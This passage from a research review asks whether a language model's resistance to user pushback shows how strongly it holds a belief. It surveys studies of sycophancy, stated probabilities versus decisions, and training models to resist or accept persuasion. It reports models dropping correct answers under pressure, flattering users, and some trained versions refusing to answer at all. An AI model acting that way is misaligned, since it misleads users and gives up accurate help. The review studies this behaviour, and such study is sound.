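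To find out whether a change lasted, the researchers asked for the agent's stance straight afterwards and again after eight unrelated exchanges. A change counted as persisting if the agent still held the new stance the second time, and as fading if it had gone back to the old one. The table compares evidence-based arguments with a baseline that used no persuasive tactic. Its figures are averages over six personalities the researchers gave each model.

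| Model | Persuasive tactic | Persisted | Faded | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | none | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | evidence | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | none | 33% | 5% | 61% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | evidence | 46% | 3% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | evidence | 81% | 0% | 19% |

Without any persuasive tactic, Llama changed its stance and kept the new one in 87% of cases. A model that chose at random each time would do this in only a quarter of cases, so Llama can't have been answering at random. Perhaps it took the repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong. After reading evidence, Llama changed its stance slightly less often, in 81% of cases. Without this baseline, the researchers would have concluded that the evidence had persuaded it in all of those cases. For GPT-4.1 nano, evidence raised the rate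 by 17 percentage points from a baseline of 52%.

A change that persists is also weaker evidence than it seems. The agent answers eight unrelated questions after changing its stance, but its own statement of the new stance is still in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments show that a model can be much less likely to change its position when its earlier answer is visible.

In other runs, the agent went on to a coding problem or a web research task instead of the unrelated questions. On the research task, agents that had read a persuasive sentence made an average of 3.1 searches and opened 5.2 different pages, compared with 2.5 and 4.2 for agents that had read a neutral sentence of similar length. On the coding problem, they spent 25 seconds, compared with 51. Individual runs varied greatly, but most of these differences were statistically significant.

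The changed opinions seem to have had little effect on the agents' work. Agents persuaded by the sentence made 3.2 searches and opened 5.3 pages, while unpersuaded agents made 3.0 searches and opened 5.2 pages. The combinations of personality and tactic that produced more lasting changes of stance did not reliably produce larger changes in the work. The two groups differed in some smaller comparisons, but in opposite directions. Persuaded agents searched more than unpersuaded agents after evidence-based arguments (5.32 searches against 3.25) and less after arguments about when it is acceptable to jump a queue (5.32 against 7.23).

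Jeong and colleagues found a clearer effect when they told the agent that it believed a claim instead of persuading it. These agents made 27% fewer searches and opened 17% fewer pages than agents told to stay neutral. However, the prompt also told them to act consistently with the belief and let it influence their judgement, so the experiment tests how a model follows an instruction about belief. A view the model reached through argument might affect its work quite differently.

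A belief can be strong without affecting unrelated work. Someone who changes their mind about university tenure has no reason to write code differently. To measure the belief's effect, the researchers would need a task in which the disputed claim matters, such as advising a university on how to recruit staff.

### Stated probabilities and decisions about the same case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) compared what models said about a case with what they decided about it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked them to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For every case, three prompts asked for the likelihood and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether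 to test the patient or vote the player out.

They then tried to explain all sixteen responses to a case with a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. In their model, the probability of taking an action is given by

logit Pr(action) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*), with *β* > 0,

where the logit is the log-odds of a probability. The condition on *β* means that a model must become more likely to act as its degree of belief rises. If a model's statements and decisions had nothing to do with each other, a value of *z* estimated from the statements would be no help in predicting the decisions.

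The strongest models' statements helped a great deal in predicting their decisions. Predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Weaker models' statements were much less informative about their decisions.

Some prompts also specified what was at stake. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise. If the event has probability *z*, the expected gain is *zr* − (1 − *z*), which is positive when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). A model that gives a patient a 25% chance of having the disease should therefore accept the bet at *r* = 4, where the threshold is 20%, and decline it at *r* = 2, where it is 33%. Smolin and Wilder also presented the choice by stating the threshold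 and by describing how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the right threshold in each version. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet.

Another experiment comes closer to showing the effect of changing a model's mind. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case several times and gave probabilities and decisions after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. So when a line of reasoning changed the probability a model gave, it tended to change the model's decision too.

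That is the best evidence here that statements and actions can share a cause, but nobody was arguing with the models. A user's objection might change only the statement, because the social reasons for conceding a point may not apply to the model's later decisions. Researchers could check this by having a user dispute the model's estimate of the probability that a patient is ill, then asking the model in the same conversation whether to test the patient.

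A model's decisions can also reflect information that its statements leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had models estimate the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and choose an action in another. Knowing a model's choice as well as its stated probability helped predict the true diagnosis, which would not happen if the stated probability contained all the relevant information the model had. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

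Agreement between what models say and what they do appears to be weaker for values than for facts. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.32 between the values models endorsed in a questionnaire and those behind their choices in everyday scenarios, compared with 0.41 for people. The questionnaire and the scenarios covered the same ten broad values but not the same situations, which would lower the correlation even for someone who always acted on their principles. Because people did only slightly better, a correlation this low doesn't show that models merely claim values they don't act on.

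### Resisting or yielding in words and in action

Suppose a model correctly says that babies under a year old shouldn't eat honey, which can cause infant botulism. The user insists at length that this is an outdated myth. Later, without mentioning honey, the user asks the model to order ingredients for a sweetened porridge for a nine-month-old. Whether or not the model conceded the point earlier, it could order honey or leave it out.

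| After the argument, the model says | It orders | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Honey is unsafe for babies | Oats and banana | A firm belief that guides action |
| Honey is unsafe for babies | Oats and honey | A verbal habit |
| The user is right, honey is fine | Oats and banana | Agreement in words only |
| The user is right, honey is fine | Oats and honey | A change of belief, at least in this conversation |

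A model gives the best evidence of a strong belief when it keeps warning against honey and also orders banana for the baby's porridge. But it might have ordered banana only because most porridge recipes for babies use fruit. To test this, the experimenter should also ask for a porridge for a four-year-old, who can safely eat honey. If the model sometimes orders honey for the older child but never for the baby, the child's age is affecting its choice, as it would if the model believed honey was unsafe for babies.

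A model that repeats the warning and then orders honey has probably learned to say the right thing about honey without acting on it. If it would have ordered honey before the argument too, its statement never guided its actions. If it began ordering honey only afterwards, the argument changed its behaviour but not its statement, and a test that counted only statements would record this as successful resistance. These inferences hold only if the user didn't ask for honey, because a model that carries out a request it disagrees with may only be obeying.

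Ordering banana after conceding the point suggests that the model agreed to please the user or to end the dispute. It changed its statement easily, but still chose what to put in the porridge based on what it had learned about honey. This should count as evidence of a strong belief, provided that the model passes the same check with the older child. On ordinary tests of resistance, the model would fail and rank below one that kept warning against honey while ordering it.

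If the model concedes and orders honey, its belief has changed in both respects, though a new conversation would restore the old one. How much this shows about the strength of the old belief depends on the argument that changed it. Giving up a well-supported fact because a user called it a myth shows little resilience, but even a model that held the fact firmly might reasonably give it up after reading what appeared to be new guidance from a health authority.

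## Resistance produced by instructions and training

A model may keep warning a user about honey because its developer trained it to maintain its position, or because its prompt includes an instruction to do so. Such training or instructions don't necessarily make the model more confident that honey is dangerous. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, by Huang, Kwak and An, shows how much instructions and training can change a model's resistance while the questions and facts stay the same.

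### Six models under different instructions

Huang and colleagues used 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and whether a message is hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with a probability of at least 95%, so that few would be borderline. GPT-4o then wrote arguments for the wrong answers, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. The researchers presented six post-trained models with up to four rounds of these arguments. After each round, they asked the original question separately, allowed only "yes" or "no", and left this question and its answer out of the conversation. They measured robustness as the percentage of answers that persuasion did not turn from right to wrong.

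GPT-4o mini averaged 71.7% when facing the plain arguments, while Llama 3.2-3B averaged 3.5%. Model size doesn't explain the ranking, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.3% and Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger, scored 32.5%.

Some variations changed a model's resistance without adding any information about the question. Prompts that gave GPT-4o mini a trait such as low self-esteem lowered its robustness by 19 points on average. Attributing the arguments to someone in authority made Mistral 7B more resistant, raising its score on general knowledge from 8.9% to 27.4%.

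Asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 also changed the results, lowering average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 points, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 61.1% to 4.9% on hateful messages with the plain arguments. But Llama 3.2-3B mostly became more resistant, and Mistral gained 36.3 points on general knowledge. The ratings were somewhat informative, because the models tended to abandon answers sooner when they had initially rated them lower.

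The researchers then collected questions that each model had answered correctly at first but got wrong after some form of persuasion. They fine-tuned each model on 400 of these questions, teaching it to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer, and set aside another 100 for testing. They also tried instructing models that had not been fine-tuned to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The scores in the table appear to come from these harder questions, so the starting figures differ from those above.

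| Model | No intervention | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, also asked for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 30.5% |

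The instruction raised GPT-4o mini's robustness by 35 points overall and by 56.3 points on the medical questions. Fine-tuning raised it slightly more, but had almost no effect on the two Llama models, even though they were trained on their own failures. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the Llama models with a technique that needs less compute, so the difference in results may be due more to the training methods than to the models.

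The Llama scores are low, but they may still overstate robustness. The published formula counts every answer that doesn't change from right to wrong as robust, including those that were wrong from the start. The fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B gave a wrong first answer to 7.9% of the questions. If the researchers applied the formula as written, the model kept only about 4% of its right answers.

### Two ways to become more resistant

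Resistance depends on how much weight a model gives a counterargument as well as on how strongly it believes its answer. The instruction changes that weight by warning GPT-4o mini that persuasive arguments are coming. Similarly, someone who hears that a car dealer exaggerates can sensibly discount the sales pitch without becoming any surer that their old car will last another year. If resistance measured how strongly a model believed its answers, the instruction would have made GPT-4o mini much surer about medical research without giving it any information about medicine, which is hard to accept.

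De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separately measured how strongly 56 models favored the true answer before any pressure and how far pressure moved them. Both are measured in the log-odds of the true answer over a false one. A model switches to the false answer only if pressure lowers the log-odds by more than their starting value. Suppose a base model starts at 2 and pressure lowers it by 3, while its post-trained version starts at 12 and is lowered by 6. The base model switches, but the post-trained model keeps its answer even though pressure moved it twice as far.

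De Marez and colleagues' results resemble this example. On the same questions, post-trained models switched answers 16.3% of the time and base models 23.3%. Post-training had raised the typical lead by 10.75, but pressure also moved the post-trained models further than the base models. After adjusting for the wider spread of the post-trained models' leads, the researchers found that the two groups were about equally sensitive to pressure. So the post-trained models resisted more mainly because they started with larger leads.

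Post-training increased models' leads far more than their knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that it made leads roughly two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of four question sets and by up to 17 points on the fourth. Because a larger lead is a higher credence, this may seem to support resistance as a measure of belief strength. But much of the added resistance seems to come from greater confidence without a matching gain in accuracy, and it makes wrong answers harder to change as well as right ones.

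### Sycophancy before and after post-training

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in base models, although many researchers have blamed it on post-training, particularly preference training, which rewards replies that people rate highly. Perez's team gave models a short biography in which a user stated an opinion, then asked a question about that opinion with two possible answers. According to Yao and colleagues, large base models already tended to agree with the user, and training on human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it. Perez's team suggested that the models had learned it from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

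In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran part of Perez and colleagues' test on OpenAI's base models and got a different result. The base models agreed with the user only about half the time, as they would by chance, and larger ones agreed no more often than smaller ones. A post-trained model, text-davinci-003, agreed 93% of the time. Small changes to the prompt and scoring didn't remove the discrepancy with the earlier results. In a separate experiment on a 52-billion-parameter model, Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while the tendency to repeat a user's mistakes showed no clear trend.

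The disagreement may arise partly because sycophancy is more than one behaviour. Yao and colleagues followed five families of open models from base model to release, 13 versions in all. When a claim came before the question, every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong, and post-training mostly preserved how models ranked such sources. When the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version abandoned more of its answers than its base model did.

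Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. A base model first goes through instruction tuning, where it learns from examples of requests and good replies, and then through preference training. The table gives the range across the three models, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
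|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer under rebuttal | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in agreement and flattery came earlier, during instruction tuning. In the first row, however, base models gave up right answers more often than the final models did, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues.

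The rebuttals probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, whereas the objection that base models resisted in Yao and colleagues' experiment gave no reason or alternative answer. Llama 3.1, a base model tested in both studies, gave up 59% of its right answers under Yang and colleagues' rebuttals and about half when Yao and colleagues had the user name a wrong option.

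Base models also change their answers for no apparent reason. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models a prewritten first verdict on a moral story as their own answer, then added a neutral user remark about looking at the question again. Partway through its training, the base model OLMo-3 7B had an average 46% probability of dropping the verdict after such a remark.

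They subtracted such changes when they followed 30 models from 10 families through training, using 741 saved versions. Most of the models already gave way to users before post-training. Post-training then raised or lowered the rate, with a median change of 11 points. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points once the developers added examples of instructions to the text the model learned to predict. Two models described as "base" may therefore have been trained on quite different text, which makes it harder to say what post-training adds.

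The questions on which a model gives way bear more directly on belief. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions these would be for released models, after accounting for how each model answered without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predictions based on its own version from the preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while predictions based on another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. On moral verdicts, predictions based on the base models removed at most 15% in six such comparisons.

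If resistance came from what a model had learned especially well in pretraining, models with the same base should have resisted on much the same questions. Post-training may have given them different moral convictions, but those would probably have shown in the answers they gave without pressure, which the analysis had already taken into account. The remaining differences in resistance seem more likely to come from how the models had learned to respond to users.

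### Training models to resist and to accept

Huang and colleagues argued only for wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored 100%. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, avoided this problem by also training models to accept good corrections. Two models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn they wrote several alternative replies, some prompted to be accepting and others to be resistant. The researchers scored each reply by counting the correct answers in it and in all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of resisting and accepting examples.

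The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on new conversations. Half of them pushed the model from a right answer towards a wrong one, and the other half pushed it from a wrong answer towards the right one.

| Training | Right answer challenged | Wrong answer corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
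| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist challenges did not achieve even that in the 70B model, although results varied greatly between runs and some of the trained versions refused to answer questions at all. In the two smaller models, it at least doubled accuracy when right answers were challenged, but cut acceptance of corrections to about a third of its former level. Balanced training also stopped the 70B model from giving in when a user challenged it without offering a reason. After the user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%.

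Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at what made a model with balanced training change its answer. A simple statistical model predicted the changes with 96.4% accuracy from six features of the model and the conversation, including how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was correct. It was 95.9% accurate with just two of the features, the probabilities the trained model gave to its current answer and to the alternative. The trained model tended to switch when it gave the alternative a high probability and its current answer a low one.

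In this case, training seems to have made resistance a better guide to credence. If two models have both learned to compare the two answers and choose the more probable one, their resistance should reflect how far they prefer one answer to the other, whereas a difference that arises because one model learned never to concede isn't evidence of what they believe. The finding is weaker evidence if the researchers calculated the probabilities with the opposing argument already in the prompt, because the probabilities would then largely reflect the model's decision.

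Later methods handle the balance in different ways. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has stated a preference, using the model's own answer to the neutral question as the target. The training doesn't depend on whether that answer is right, so it removes the effect of the user's preference on wrong answers too. That is reasonable when the preference comes with no evidence, but it doesn't teach the model which objections to accept. The method in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. The model itself labels which words in the prompt are pressure and which are relevant information, and the method reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information.

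Whether a model can balance the two may also depend on how much it can write. In Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, the user told small open models that an answer didn't seem right. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before answering again, it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% but corrected 43.2%. For a model that is right a share *a* of the time, corrects a share *c* of its errors and gives up a share *k* of its right answers, accuracy changes by

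(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, so the longer replies raised its accuracy by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points. A test that counted only abandoned right answers would have shown that longer replies made the model less resistant, although they also made it more accurate.

When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, Lee also stopped it from giving up right answers by altering its activations. The share it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model became more rigid but no more accurate. An instruction not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect on the same model, so the large gains from instructions in Huang and colleagues' experiment don't extend to every model and challenge.

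### What developers say they train

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users found too flattering, and withdrew it a few days later. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, OpenAI said it had trained too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other training signals that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had thought the model was slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI later reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic.

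*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including values that stay stable under pressure. Anthropic uses the document in training and expects that explaining the reasons for these aims will make good values more likely to develop, though it warns that Claude may not always match the description. The constitution also contains a few absolute rules, such as never giving meaningful help with a biological attack (Fortune, 2026). A model that follows such a rule should refuse however good the user's argument seems, so its refusal doesn't show that it found the argument weak.

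Other training deals with disagreement more directly. Anthropic identified situations in which Claude was especially likely to be sycophantic when giving relationship advice, and used them to create synthetic training data. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained on this data, was sycophantic in such conversations half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Sokol and colleagues cite other Anthropic documentation that describes synthetic data for Opus 4.7 about users who push back.

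Anthropic counts resistance to challenge in a model's favour when it measures sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of an automatic classifier that assessed whether Claude would "maintain positions when challenged", speak frankly, and give praise in proportion to merit. This standard is sensible when the model's first opinion is sound, but a developer who uses it to choose between models may pick one that keeps a poor opinion over one that reconsiders it.

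These efforts aim to change how a model responds to people, not how sure it is that honey is unsafe for babies. Training of this kind may explain some of the greater resistance of newer models, including those that held out longest in Sokol and colleagues' conversations. Sokol and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to any particular stage of training, because they couldn't separate the effects of training from those of system instructions.

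### Whether the origin of resistance matters

One view is that training a model to hold firm only adds a behaviour on top of whatever it believes. A call-centre worker with a script for refusing refunds can reject every argument a customer makes without having an opinion on whether the customer deserves a refund. The fine-tuning results fit this view well. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 400 questions, and it then defended its answers to questions outside the training set. The training could hardly have taught it anything about those questions, so it must mainly have learned how to respond to persuasion.

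Sokol and colleagues argue that a commitment installed in post-training could in principle be as central to a model as one that came from the original training text. They propose checking whether the model's resistance extends to new kinds of pressure, new orders of argument and claims it wasn't specifically trained to defend. They would count resistance that generalises in this way as real persistence, whatever its origin, and resistance that holds only against familiar challenges as a superficial constraint.

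The origin of a model's resistance doesn't seem to settle, by itself, how strongly the model believes something. A doctor may first have learned not to prescribe antibiotics for a cold because an examiner required it. If she now explains why they wouldn't work, notices when a colleague's plan assumes that they would, and doesn't prescribe them, she believes as firmly as anyone that they don't work. Slocum and colleagues found something similar in language models. They deliberately implanted claims in the models, which then used many of those claims in related tasks.

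Some trained resistance is superficial by the generalisation test. Just asking for a confidence rating reduced the fine-tuned Mistral's robustness from 79.3% to 51.2% and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B's from 63.1% to 33.9%. GPT-4o mini's stayed at almost 99%.

But passing the test isn't enough to show that a model believes a particular claim. The call-centre worker's refusals also generalise to arguments the script never mentioned. The more unrelated claims a model defends after the same training, the more likely it is that the training made it reluctant to concede in general. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist also made it reject most valid corrections. Its resistance had generalised across questions, but this was no reason to think it had become surer of each answer.

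Looking at how the model uses the claim in reasoning and action would help to decide between the two views. Suppose a developer trains a model to resist persuasion, using conversations that never mention honey. If the training only adds a behaviour, the model should defend the warning about honey more firmly but choose ingredients for the baby's porridge as it did before. If the training also makes the warning influence the model's actions more, the model should leave honey out more reliably, even when nobody has raised the subject. Huang and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models only for yes-or-no answers, which can't distinguish these outcomes.
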